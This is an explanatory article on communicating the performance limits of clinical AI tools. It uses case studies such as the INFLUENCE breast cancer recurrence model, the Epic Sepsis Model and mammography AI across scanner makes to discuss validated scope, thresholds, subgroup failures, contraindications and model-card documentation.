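# Communicating the Performance Limits of Clinical AI: Validated Scope, Contraindications and Uncertainty at the Point of Use

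## What a stated limit is and who has to act on it

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that takes information about a patient, such as a scan, blood results or a medical record, and returns a finding, a risk estimate or a recommendation. Developers test such a system on particular patients, with particular equipment, for a particular task, and the results may not hold under other conditions. A stated limit is a notice to other people about which patients the tests left out, on which cases the system made too many errors, or which decisions its makers never meant it to support.

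INFLUENCE, a Dutch online tool for women who have had breast cancer surgery, shows how such limits arise. It estimates the chance that the cancer will return within five years in the same breast or nearby lymph nodes (a locoregional recurrence), or that a new cancer will appear in the other breast (a contralateral cancer). Dutch guidelines recommend the same yearly mammogram and examination for nearly every patient. Völkel, Hueting and colleagues (2021), in *Improved risk estimation of locoregional recurrence, secondary contralateral tumors and distant metastases*, argued that individual risk estimates could spare many women unnecessary visits. Van Maaren, Hueting and colleagues (2024), in *The INFLUENCE 3.0 model*, rebuilt the tool from the registry records of almost 60,000 women. They used conventional regression for one prediction and random survival forests, a machine-learning method,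 for the others.

### The terms, and the drug label as a model

A system's intended use is the task, patients, users and setting for which its maker offers it. INFLUENCE 3.0, for example, is intended to help patients and clinicians decide together how often to schedule check-ups after curative treatment. The validated scope covers the patients, inputs, equipment and settings for which someone has measured performance, and it can be narrower than the intended use. When Van Maaren and colleagues published version 3.0, they had tested it only by resampling the Dutch records they had used to build it. They expected it to give valid results in the Netherlands but called for separate validation in other populations.

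Clinicians already know the drug label, which sorts limits into kinds. In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations (2017) prescribes its sections. The indications correspond to the intended use, and the manufacturer must support each indication with substantial evidence. If the evidence covers only some patients, such as those with mild disease, the label must describe that limitation.

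In drug labeling, a contraindication is a situation in which nobody should use the drug because the risk clearly outweighs any possible benefit. The manufacturer may list only "known hazards and not theoretical possibilities", and must write "None" if there are none. A warning requires less proof. The manufacturer must add one as soon as there is reasonable evidence that the drug causes a significant hazard, even if causation has not been established, and the prescriber then decides how to manage the risk. Similarly, a contraindication for an AI system rules out using it in some condition because the expected harm outweighs the benefit, while a warning identifies a hazard that the clinician can manage.

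Some hazards are plausible even though nobody has observed them yet. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Warnings and Precautions, Contraindications, and Boxed Warning Sections of Labeling* (2011) distinguishes "anticipated" reactions, which are supported by data from animals or related drugs, from purely theoretical ones. Of these two, only an anticipated reaction can justify a contraindication.

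### How testers express performance

Five measures recur in statements about clinical AI.

- **Sensitivity** is the share of people with a condition whom the system correctly flags.
- **Specificity** is the share of people without the condition whom the system correctly leaves unflagged.
- **Positive predictive value** is the share of flagged people who really have the condition, and it drops when the condition is rare.
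- **AUC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it, so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.
- **Calibration** is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: of cases given 20%, about 20% turn out positive.

A model can do well on one performance measure and badly on another. Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. One clinician said that a model with an AUC of 0.88 is still poor if its balance of sensitivity and specificity is wrong for the clinical question. Van Maaren and colleagues rate their own tool's five-year AUCs (0.68 to 0.77) as poor to moderate,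 but recommend it because predicted and observed risks differ by about one percentage point at most. That gap is small, but most of these women have a risk of only a few percent.

The failure boundary marks the conditions beyond which error rates rise above what is acceptable for the task. It can depend on the scanner, the patient or time. *Belgian validation of the INFLUENCE 3.0 model* (Van der Vorst, Grimberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a German test of the first INFLUENCE version. Its AUC for locoregional recurrence was a respectable 0.73 overall but fell each year, reaching 0.50 by the fifth. By then, the tool had crossed its failure boundary for distinguishing higher-risk women from lower-risk ones.

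### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

A tablet has the same composition in every hospital, and next year's batch matches this year's. Neither is true of software performance.

INFLUENCE 2.0 was unsuitable for women who had received drug treatment before surgery (neoadjuvant therapy), and its developers had excluded the most locally advanced tumors because they had too few cases. Version 3.0 covers both groups but no longer predicts distant metastases. A clinician who had learned the limits of version 2.0 would therefore turn away patients whom version 3.0 covers, and look for a metastasis estimate that it no longer gives. In the MHRA's *Transparency for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2024), the UK, US and Canadian regulators suggest timely notices to users whenever a device changes.

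Performance also depends on the site. Van der Vorst and colleagues ran INFLUENCE 3.0 on the records of 8,548 women treated at the University Hospitals Leuven in Belgium. Its predictions held up for locoregional recurrence but not for contralateral cancer, at least among women without neoadjuvant therapy, for whom the five-year AUC was 0.53, against 0.68 in the Dutch data. These women differed from their Dutch counterparts in many ways. Screening had found 37% of the cancers in Leuven and 47% in the Netherlands, and surgeons had cleared the armpit lymph nodes of 57% of the Leuven women but only 15% of the Dutch women. The researchers could not attribute the failure to any particular difference, and repeating the analysis on a more recent and uniform group did not help. Probably no one could have predicted this result from the tool's documentation without testing it in Leuven, which is why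 the MHRA principles include instructions for local testing among the information that makers might supply.

### Tested and works, tested and fails, not tested

People often blur three statements about a system, and each calls for a different response from the clinician.

"Tested and works" describes the Leuven result for locoregional recurrence. A clinician there can use the estimate, alongside everything else known about the patient, when planning check-ups for patients like those in the test. How strong the statement is depends on the size of the test. Among Leuven women who had received neoadjuvant therapy, the five-year AUC was 0.83, but only 28 of them had a recurrence in that time, and the plausible range was 0.75 to 0.90.

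The contralateral result in women without neoadjuvant therapy falls under "tested and fails". The model failed only at ranking patients, so the clinician should not use its output for that task. Van der Vorst and colleagues advise against tailoring check-ups to the predicted risk. They add that it is not misleading as a rough estimate, since calibration was acceptable and nearly all the predictions fell between 1% and 2%. The failure would justify a contraindication only if acting on the prediction were likely to do more harm than good.

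INFLUENCE 3.0 is "not tested" in men, whom the developers excluded from the data. There is no evidence that the tool works or fails in men. The sensible default is to decide as one would without the tool, and to ask the hospital to test it if such patients are common. Assuming that an untested tool works exposes the patient to an unknown error rate. Assuming that it fails also has a drawback, because a group that researchers left out may then never get a tool that would have served it well.

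Missing tests are common. According to *External validation of 87 clinical prediction models supporting clinical decisions*, researchers have externally validated (tested on data not used in development) only a few of the many models for breast cancer treatment decisions. An empty list of limits could therefore mean that testers looked for failures and found none, or that nobody looked. Drug labels partly avoid this ambiguity. For example, the manufacturer must state in the pregnancy section when no human data exist.

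### When the tool is sound and the decision is wrong

Unlike a drug, which acts on the body directly, a prediction can do harm only through a decision that someone bases on it. An accurate prediction can therefore be safe to use for one decision and dangerous for another. Van Maaren and colleagues write that INFLUENCE 3.0 is "explicitly not meant" for choosing treatment.

The tool's inputs include the treatments a woman has received, such as chemotherapy and radiotherapy. A clinician who enters the same woman twice, once with chemotherapy and once without, cannot take the difference between the two risks as the benefit of chemotherapy. Treatment was not randomized, so the women who received chemotherapy already differed from those who did not, and the difference in risk mixes the effect of the drug with the reasons for giving it. The developers found an example in their own model, where immediate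 breast reconstruction is linked to recurrence risk, which they attribute to women with a better prognosis getting reconstruction more often. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) calls the general problem "causal blind spots".

Testing the tool on check-up planning would not reveal this hazard, because the tool can be perfectly calibrated for that purpose and still mislead about treatment. In drug-label terms, this is closest to an anticipated hazard. There may be no count of injured patients, but the way the data arose gives a solid reason to expect wrong answers. That arguably warrants a contraindication, which is stronger than a note that the use is untested.

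Mingels and colleagues write that INFLUENCE was applied to decisions about primary therapy, the initial treatment of the cancer, and that inadequate treatment recommendations followed. For the misuse, they cite a 2022 scoping review by Zhao and colleagues of web-based tools that support breast cancer treatment decisions. For the consequences, they cite a 2023 article by INFLUENCE's developers on the use and misuse of risk prediction tools. Because a scoping review surveys published tools, not patient care, the episode is better evidence that specialists can misclassify a tool's purpose than that patients were harmed. Misclassification is still worrying, since a clinician looking for help with a treatment decision might well start from a review like this.

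### From measurement to action

A limit can protect a patient only if someone measures it, writes it down and delivers it to where clinicians work, and a clinician then notices it, understands it and acts on it.

Many limits are not properly established or reported when a model is developed. *The majority of 922 prediction models*, a systematic review of models for breast cancer treatment decisions published between 2010 and 2020, rated 878 (95%) at high risk of bias, so even their reported performance is doubtful. Most of the models also had flawed methods or did not follow reporting guidelines.

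Writing the limit down takes clinical as well as technical knowledge. The AI experts whom Mingels and colleagues interviewed complained that developers write too vaguely in the limitations sections of standard documents, such as model cards (short structured summaries of a model). One explained that a developer without much clinical background can hardly judge which limits are critical. In its drug guidance, the FDA addresses the same vagueness by telling manufacturers to avoid phrases like "use with caution" and to name a specific step, such as a lower dose or more frequent monitoring.

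Delivery means presenting the limit at the point of use, when a clinician sees an output on screen and decides what to do. Van Maaren and colleagues stated their restriction on treatment decisions in a journal article, but clinicians use an online tool, so the restriction does little good unless it also appears there. Even then, clinicians may not notice it; those interviewed expected disclaimers to go unread.

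Clinicians also have to understand the performance figures they are given. One clinician could work out what a figure meant each time but could not say whether the value was good. These clinicians wanted to know when an output was good enough to support a treatment decision.

Finally, a clinician may understand a limit and overrule it. One interviewee objected to fixed age limits because some 72-year-olds are fitter than their age suggests, and preferred to rely on clinical judgment. That argument is fair when the question is whether a patient can tolerate an operation, but it is weaker for a prediction model, because a fit 72-year-old still falls outside the data if testing stopped at 70. The interviews covered 16 volunteers, and all eight clinicians worked in specialized or academic centers, so the interviews show what kinds of breakdown occur but not how often.

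### The readers and their decisions

Different people need the same limit for different decisions.

| Reader | Decision | What the reader needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Whether the maker may sell the system, and for which intended use | Whether the tests cover the patients and tasks that the maker claims |
| Hospital AI committee | Whether to adopt the system, in which departments, and when to withdraw it | Which of the hospital's own patients fall outside the validated scope, and how the system performs locally |
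| Integration engineer | Which data to feed in, which cases to block, and where outputs and warnings appear | Required equipment, formats and input ranges, and what changed in the latest version |
| Treating clinician | Whether to rely on this output for this patient | Whether the patient resembles those in the tests, where the system fails, and how uncertain the output is |

The MHRA principles list device users, patients, and people who make decisions about the device, including administrators, payers and governing bodies. They do not name integration engineers, though "support staff" may include them. The omission matters because engineers can make the software enforce a limit even if nobody reads it. Several experts in the Dutch interviews thought it safest to build the scope into the software, for instance by blocking predictions for patients outside it. The clinicians were divided on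 this.

The decision to adopt a tool may also depend on factors other than its limits. *Bridging the gap*, a study of why breast cancer clinicians start using a prediction model, found that accessibility, cost and ease of use mattered slightly more than measures such as AUC and calibration. If a committee weighs these factors the same way, the treating clinician may be the first person to ask whether the system suits a particular patient. An AUC for a whole test population helps a regulator compare products, but it doesn't answer that question.

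## How validated scope and failure rates are established

Whether a system suits a particular patient depends on which patients the testers included and how they counted errors. To state limits they can defend, testers define which patients the test covers, fix the score at which the system raises an alarm, and run the system on data its developers did not use. They then repeat the test at other hospitals, split the results by type of patient and equipment, and report how uncertain each figure is.

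Much of the best evidence on these steps concerns one product, the Epic Sepsis Model. It scores hospital patients every 15 minutes for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Epic Systems, a US maker of electronic health records, released the model in 2018 and rebuilt it as version 2 in 2022.

### Who counts as a patient, and what counts as a case

A validation study's results apply only to the kinds of cases it included. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 of Epic's sepsis model on 227,091 adult hospital encounters at four US health systems. On Epic's advice, they discarded scores from a patient's first hour if no complete blood count (a routine laboratory test) was available, because those early scores were erratic. The analysis therefore left out patients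 who developed sepsis within that hour, who made up 10% to 30% of all sepsis cases, depending on the health system. The published accuracy figures do not cover these patients, so the absence of an alert in the first hour should not reassure a clinician.

Testers also need a reference standard, the rule for deciding who really had the condition. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran version 2 of the model silently on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in the northeastern US, and scored it against three established definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.94 under the definition used for US hospital quality reporting and 0.85 under the one used for public health surveillance. It was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, the most common definition in research and the one the hospitals had used to train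 the model. The number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, depending on the definition.

In cancer screening, the length of follow-up matters just as much. Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, calculated that Swedish radiologists caught 93% of cancers with a one-year follow-up, but only 54% with a three-year follow-up. A short follow-up makes the radiologists look better, since many of the cancers found within a year are found because a radiologist recalled the woman. An AI system compared with them over one year will therefore look worse than it would over three.

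Testers must decide what counts as a correct prediction. In their main analysis, Wong and colleagues tested whether the score crossed the threshold at any time before sepsis began, and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. When they tested whether each individual score predicted sepsis within the next four hours, the AUCs fell to between 0.75 and 0.86, and staff would have had to evaluate 24 to 69 alerts to find one case.

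### The threshold and what an alert means

A score becomes an alert when it crosses a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more cases and produces more false alarms. Testers should set the threshold before they see the test results, because one chosen to perform best on one set of patients will usually perform somewhat worse on another.

A threshold that works at one hospital may not work at another. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Wong and colleagues had to set the threshold at 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. With Emory's threshold, the Michigan hospital would have caught fewer than 60%.

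Even with sensitivity and specificity held constant, the meaning of an alert changes with how common the condition is. The positive predictive value (PPV) is

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Even if a sepsis alert's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, fewer of its alerts are right when sepsis is rarer. With 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, among 1,000 patients of whom 10% have sepsis, it flags 80 of the 100 patients with sepsis and 90 of the 900 without it, so 80 of 170 alerts (47%) are right. If only 2% have sepsis, it flags 16 of the 20 patients with sepsis and 98 of the 980 without it, so 16 of 114 alerts (14%) are right. A nurse who responds to every alert will then find sepsis about once in seven tries instead of once in two, although the software is no worse at telling the two groups apart.

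Wong and colleagues' test at four health systems shows the same effect in practice. Each threshold below is the one that catches 60% of cases, and the specificity and PPV are given at that threshold.

| Health system | Encounters with sepsis, after exclusions | AUC | Threshold | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 26% |
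| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 20% |

The model ranked patients most accurately at MetroHealth, but its alerts were correct less often there than in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common.

Test sets with a high proportion of diseased cases inflate the PPV for the same reason. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool* tested software that looks for prostate cancer in biopsies, using 150 slides, of which 109 were malignant. The researchers warn that in a laboratory with less cancer, a larger share of positive results could be false at the same sensitivity and specificity.

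### Separate data, then other hospitals

A model can learn quirks of the records used to develop it, so its results on those records are usually better than they would be on new patients. Testing the model on patients kept out of development removes part of this bias. External validation at other hospitals also shows whether the model depended on one hospital's practices.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (*JAMA Internal Medicine*, 2021) retrospectively tested version 1 of Epic's sepsis model, which hundreds of US hospitals were already using. The study covered 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 adults at the University of Michigan's health system between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalizations (7%). The model's AUC was 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.64), whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.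 At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of all hospitalizations but missed 1,709 sepsis cases (67%). These counts imply that about 12% of the flagged hospitalizations involved sepsis. The model also added little to what clinicians already knew, since it identified only 183 patients with sepsis (7% of all sepsis cases) who had not received timely antibiotics.

Some of the gap between the claimed and measured accuracy of Epic's sepsis prediction tool came from the reference standard. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the researchers, who did not think Epic's analysis was wrong but objected that it had identified sepsis from billing codes alone and that the two teams timed its onset differently.

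Version 1 also used antibiotics as a predictor. A clinician who orders antibiotics often suspects infection already, so a model can score well by detecting the clinician's suspicion. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) argues that such a model needs a separate evaluation for use before clinicians have recognized the condition. Kamran and colleagues did this for version 1 in 2024. Dutta and colleagues report that its AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when the evaluation included only predictions made before treatment.

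Other early validations of version 1 gave mixed results, with AUCs as high as 0.83. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* describes a meta-analysis in which Northwell Health researchers found an average AUC of 0.65 for the sepsis model, below the range Epic had reported. Epic replied that most of the studies concerned its first-generation models.

Version 2 is a different type of model, and hospitals can adjust it to their own past records before switching it on. It performed better when Wong and colleagues ran both versions on the same patients, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1. Its AUCs were 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers measured it against the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis. One weakness is that the study's definition of sepsis requires cultures and antibiotics, so a patient whom nobody treated could not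 count as a missed case. The older results still matter to some hospitals because, as of August 2025, Epic reported that more than 100 organizations were using version 1 and 95 were using version 2.

Other vendors' performance figures can also fail to hold in practice, but the tool may still be useful. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) covers two emergency departments where about 0.3% of children's visits involved sepsis. At that rate, the hypothetical alert above would be right less than 3% of the times it fired. The model studied performed worse than its vendor had reported. After the hospitals introduced it, however, children with sepsis received their first dose of fluids about 17 minutes sooner on average. Deaths fell from 6% to 4%, but that difference could be due to chance. Other changes in care could also explain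 both improvements, because the study compared results only before and after the model was introduced.

A model could perform poorly in a conventional external validation and still be adequate for the hospital that wants to use it, because the two groups of patients may differ. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) proposes separately assessing performance on the outside patients who resemble those the target hospital treats. In its experiments, prediction errors grew as patients became less similar.

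### How much a small group can prove

A system that misses none of the 30 positive cases in a subgroup could still have a true miss rate of almost 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If the true miss rate were p, the chance of seeing no misses in 30 independent cases would be (1 − p)³⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 9.5%. The "rule of three" approximates this upper limit as 3/n after n cases without a miss. Lowering the limit to 1% therefore takes about 300 positive cases without a miss, and where 2% of patients have the condition, finding 300 means testing about 15,000 people.

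Published subgroups are often far smaller. In *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis*, Agarwal, Rau and colleagues (2025) tested Lunit INSIGHT CXR, a commercial tool for adult chest X-rays, on 958 children at a German hospital. The tool found both cases of pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall) and all six cases of a widened mediastinum (the central part of the chest). The rule of three is too rough for such small numbers, but the exact calculation allows true miss rates of up to 78% and 39%, respectively. The researchers sensibly reported the raw counts and said they were too small for reliable accuracy figures.

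The same caution applies to scanners from different manufacturers. In *Image-Level Data Augmentation for Radiomics-Based Classification*, researchers trained a model on scans from GE machines and tested it on 13 patients scanned on Siemens machines. The AUC was 0.88, with an interval from 0.64 (poor) to 1.00 (perfect), and the researchers declined to conclude that the model works across scanners.

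### What the average conceals

Large tests have narrow confidence intervals, but their overall figures can still hide where a model fails. When Dutta and colleagues tested the Epic model at Mass General Brigham, its AUC was 0.89 across all encounters but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department, who accounted for about three quarters of the sepsis cases. The overall figure was higher largely because 68% of encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and very few of those patients had sepsis. The overall AUC therefore includes many easy comparisons, such as a seriously ill inpatient with someone who has a sprained ankle, but a ward doctor needs the model to tell one sick inpatient from another. For sepsis within eight hours, the AUC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

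This may partly explain why version 2 looked best at Emory and MetroHealth, where the median stay was about five hours. Wong and colleagues suggest that sepsis is also easier to predict when it begins before a patient reaches the hospital.

### Groups that nobody recorded

Testers can compare a model's performance only between patient groups that they can identify. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes a model that detected pneumothorax on chest X-rays with an AUC of 0.87. A radiologist who reviewed its errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. The researchers then labeled every pneumothorax case in the test set by whether a drain was present. The AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without.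 Because 80% of the cases had drains, the overall AUC mostly reflected patients who had already been treated, while the model did worse on untreated patients, whose lives might depend on a diagnosis.

The researchers compared three ways of finding such groups. Experts can list and label the important subtypes in advance, but this protects only against failures they have thought of. It showed that a model that caught 98% of hip fractures overall caught only 90% of subtle ones. A specialist can instead review the errors for patterns, as with the drains, but may overlook rare ones. Software can also cluster similar cases and look for clusters with many errors. For pneumothorax, this produced a high-error cluster in which 17% of patients had drains and a low-error cluster in which 84% did. Clustering revealed little on a set of bone and joint X-rays.

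*Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that the patient and scanner details most readily available to developers do not always match the groups in which models fail. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) explains why clustering may also miss these groups. Developers train networks to ignore irrelevant variation between images, so the network's internal representation may no longer contain the differences a tester is looking for.

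### Equipment

In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial system, ProFound AI 3.1, on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening program. They simulated the AI deciding alone, with a threshold of 23 out of 100 for all machines. Overall, it flagged 84% of the cancers. It flagged about 90% on Siemens and GE machines, but only 23 of 35 (66%) on the Philips MicroDose L50. Scores were lower on Philips images. The median score for cancers that radiologists had found was 28, compared with about 75 on the other two machines.

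Lowering the Philips threshold to 16 raised sensitivity to 77%. That figure may be slightly high, because the researchers had too few cancers to split the data and so chose and tested the threshold on the same images. They suspect that sensitivity was lower at the original threshold because the developer trained the system on too few images from this device. According to a company executive, most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. Image processing could also be responsible.

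When Schurz and colleagues tested three AI systems in Sweden, all three did better on Philips images than on GE images. The danger came from applying a threshold set on one make to images from the other. Using a Philips threshold on GE images cut cancer detection by 13% to 33%, depending on the AI system. Using a GE threshold on Philips images increased detection by 11% to 33%, but raised false positives by at least 63% and, for two of the systems, more than fivefold.

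Some systems perform similarly on different equipment. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* reports that a mammography system had a sensitivity of 77% to 80% on three makes of scanner in the UK. In *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model*, researchers rescanned slides from the same hospital system on different scanners, and the AUC for a lung cancer biomarker stayed between 0.87 and 0.88. It was lower at two outside institutions, at 0.77 and 0.81, a difference that changing the scanner alone had not reproduced.

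### Children

Children differ from adults in anatomy and the diseases they get. *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* (Laborie, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of imaging tools trained on adults and used on children without adaptation. Eighteen reported a loss of performance. Tools that found 68% to 100% of lung nodules in adults found 26% to 68% in children. Across all types of task, results were worst in children aged two and under.

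The chest X-ray tool that Agarwal and colleagues tested did much better, with an AUC of 0.94 for any relevant finding. It was weaker at ages 2 to 6 (0.91) than at 7 to 14 (0.96), possibly because it mistook the thymus, a gland that is large in young children, for an enlarged heart. Raising the threshold from the adult value of 15 to 44.5, the best value for these children, would reduce false alarms from 134 to about 58, but the tool would miss 40 of the 200 children with a relevant finding instead of 25. Whether that is an improvement depends on what happens to a child after a false alarm and after a miss.

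### When a failure justifies a contraindication

General device rules have given less guidance on contraindications than drug rules. FDA's *Device Labeling Guidance*, a memo to the agency's reviewers, notes that existing device labeling regulations did not define contraindications, warnings or precautions. Under the drug-label standard, contraindicating an AI system requires evidence that clinicians who act on its output would probably do worse than clinicians without it; poor accuracy alone is not enough. The pediatric sepsis model fell short of its vendor's figures, but there is no sign that it left children worse off, so its limits warrant local performance figures and perhaps a warning.

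The Swiss results come closer to justifying a contraindication. Suppose a screening program requires a sensitivity of at least 85%. At the general threshold, the 95% interval for sensitivity on the Philips device is 48% to 81%, so the program can say that the system failed. The AI also missed 12 cancers on that device that radiologists had found, so harm is likely if it decides alone. Together, these findings arguably rule out unsupervised use on that device at that threshold. At the lower threshold, the interval is 60% to 90%, which includes 85%. The sample of 35 cancers is too small to settle whether the system passes, so the program can say only that it is "not validated".

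However, ProFound AI's maker intends it to assist a radiologist who also reads the image, and Blum and colleagues could not simulate that. They worry that a radiologist used to other machines might dismiss a suspicious finding on a Philips image because its score is low. A warning is appropriate here because a radiologist who knows that scores tend to be lower on Philips images can allow for it.

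The evidence for children under two is mostly indirect. Agarwal and colleagues excluded this age group, so their study supports only the label "not validated". The losses that Laborie and colleagues found with other tools give more reason to expect failure, much like an anticipated hazard in drug labeling, and could support a contraindication for a specific decision. If a tool misses between a third and three quarters of children's lung nodules, a negative result does not justify ending the search, but a nodule it marks may still deserve a look. A contraindication against using negative results to rule out nodules would prevent the harm and keep that benefit.

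A contraindication has to describe something the clinician can recognize before using the software. "Do not use for subtle hip fractures" is useless, because a clinician who already knew the fracture was there would not need the software. A workable warning is that a negative result does not rule out a fracture when the examination suggests one.

Wording that is too broad leaves out good evidence. "Not for use in children" would exclude ten-year-olds along with infants, even though the chest X-ray tool did well in the older group and, when Agarwal and colleagues wrote, the FDA had cleared no computer-aided detection product specifically for children. "Performance may vary with equipment" is too vague. It is true of nearly every imaging system and doesn't help the radiologist decide what to do.

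Stating a limit too narrowly leaves other patients at risk. If the only stated limit is low sensitivity on the Philips MicroDose L50, a hospital whose machine was not in the Swiss test may assume that the system works well on it. A better statement would give the software version, the threshold and the result on the L50, where the system flagged 23 of 35 cancers, and would list the machines on which nobody has tested the system.

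## What the documentation should say

A hospital can act on a result such as "23 of 35 cancers flagged on this scanner" only if the maker has written it down where people will look. Since 2018, researchers and industry groups have proposed several short, standard documents for this purpose, first for software developers and later for hospitals and clinicians.

### From the model card to the clinical label

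*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers publish a one- or two-page record with every model they release. The card has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that could affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, results, ethical considerations, and caveats. It should report results for separate groups of people, and for combinations such as age and sex, so that readers can see bad results that a good average would obscure. Out-of-scope uses have a separate heading, inspired by the warning labels on food and toys. One sample entry is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (a token is a word or part of a word), which a user can check before running the model.

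Developers have filled in model cards unevenly. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) reports that almost all cards state intended uses but fewer discuss limitations or inappropriate uses. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), Chae, Kim and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a public library of AI models. Of these, 498 had a card and 376 had fields about safety, but the safety sections often consisted of disclaimers such as "may generate harmful content" and didn't describe the tests or the failures observed. Popular models were no better documented than others.

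When developers write their own headings, a buyer comparing two models may also have to search for the same fact in each document. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found usage information under 97 different section names. Most of this evidence concerns general-purpose models, and medical products may do better, but it is still a reason to give clinical documents fixed headings.

The clinical version began with a question about a model at Duke University's health system in North Carolina. The model uses data available at admission to estimate a patient's risk of dying in the hospital, and the team that built it wanted it to prompt early conversations about goals of care and palliative care. According to *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users* (Sendak, Gao and colleagues, 2020), someone then asked whether it could also help decide who should go to intensive care.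 The team remembered an earlier model that had rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die. Those patients did well because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, so a hospital that rationed beds by that model's score could have withdrawn the treatment that was keeping them alive.

In *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model*, Brajer, Cozzi and colleagues (2020) included a restriction on the model's use in a one-page fact sheet styled like an over-the-counter drug label. Sendak and colleagues developed the idea into a template called Model Facts. It covers the model's name, location and version; a summary; how the model calculates the score; its performance; directions for use; warnings; and other information.

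Model Facts changed the intended reader from a developer to a clinician. A hospital that adopts a model needs a new label with its own results, much as it needs local figures on antibiotic resistance. The sample label, for a sepsis model, warns against using the model after a patient's first episode of sepsis, in intensive care without further evaluation, or to assign treatment automatically. Sendak and colleagues presented the design as a draft that needed rigorous testing. Duke later made such sheets for its own machine-learning projects, as *Accelerating health system innovation* describes. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance* adds fields for a US disclosure rule.

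The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose working group included hospitals and technology companies, adapted the card for buying and overseeing products. CHAI's (2024) draft has three columns of results, for usefulness, fairness and safety. In each column, the maker must give the goal, the result, an interpretation, the test data and the type of test (internal, external, local or prospective). A reader can then see whether an impressive figure comes from the maker's own data. CHAI still calls the card a draft on its *Applied Model Card* page, although makers can now complete it online and publish it in a public registry.

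### Filling in the fields

Brajer and colleagues reported enough about the Duke mortality model to fill in most of the fields a clinical document needs. The entries below come from their study of 75,247 hospitalizations, except the last, which describes what a hospital should supply.

| Field | Entry for the Duke mortality model |
|---|---|
| Intended use and user | Helps hospital teams identify adults at high risk of dying during this stay, so that they can consider palliative care or discuss goals of care |
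| Patients included | Adults with an order for inpatient admission, at one academic and two community hospitals |
| Patients excluded | Anyone under 18; nobody has tested the model in more distant regions |
| Contraindication | Do not use the score to prioritize patients for intensive care or to limit treatment |
| Inputs required | Demographics, vital signs, laboratory results and medications recorded before the admission order; the score appears 5 to 29 hours after admission |
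| Performance | AUC 0.86 (95% interval 0.83 to 0.90) in a silent test on live records, with the scores hidden from clinicians; in the 2014–2015 test data, at a threshold of 0.04, about 12 alerts per 100 admissions, of which 1 or 2 are correct, catching 61% of deaths |
| Known failure mode | Misses more deaths when vital signs, laboratory results or medication data are missing |
| What the output does not mean | A low score does not mean that the patient can do without intensive treatment |
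| Version and date | Trained on admissions from October 2014 to December 2015; tested silently on live records from February to April 2019 |
| Contact | The team that can investigate a fault and switch the model off, with a telephone number |

The intended use should name a decision. *Transparency-First Medical Language Models* (Laitinen Imanov, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for documenting clinical language models, asks for a "clinical boundary" stating who uses the output, at what point in the work, and who checks it. The phrase "decision support" specifies none of these. Naming the user precisely also helps a hospital tell whether its own staff qualify. The 2024 version of CHAI's sample card for Aidoc software that looks for bleeding inside the skull on CT scans and alerts staff to suspicious cases gives the user as an "appropriately trained medical specialist". The registry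 entry, Aidoc's *BriefCase-Triage for Intracranial Hemorrhage (ICH)*, lists emergency physicians, radiologists, neurosurgeons and specialists in three other fields.

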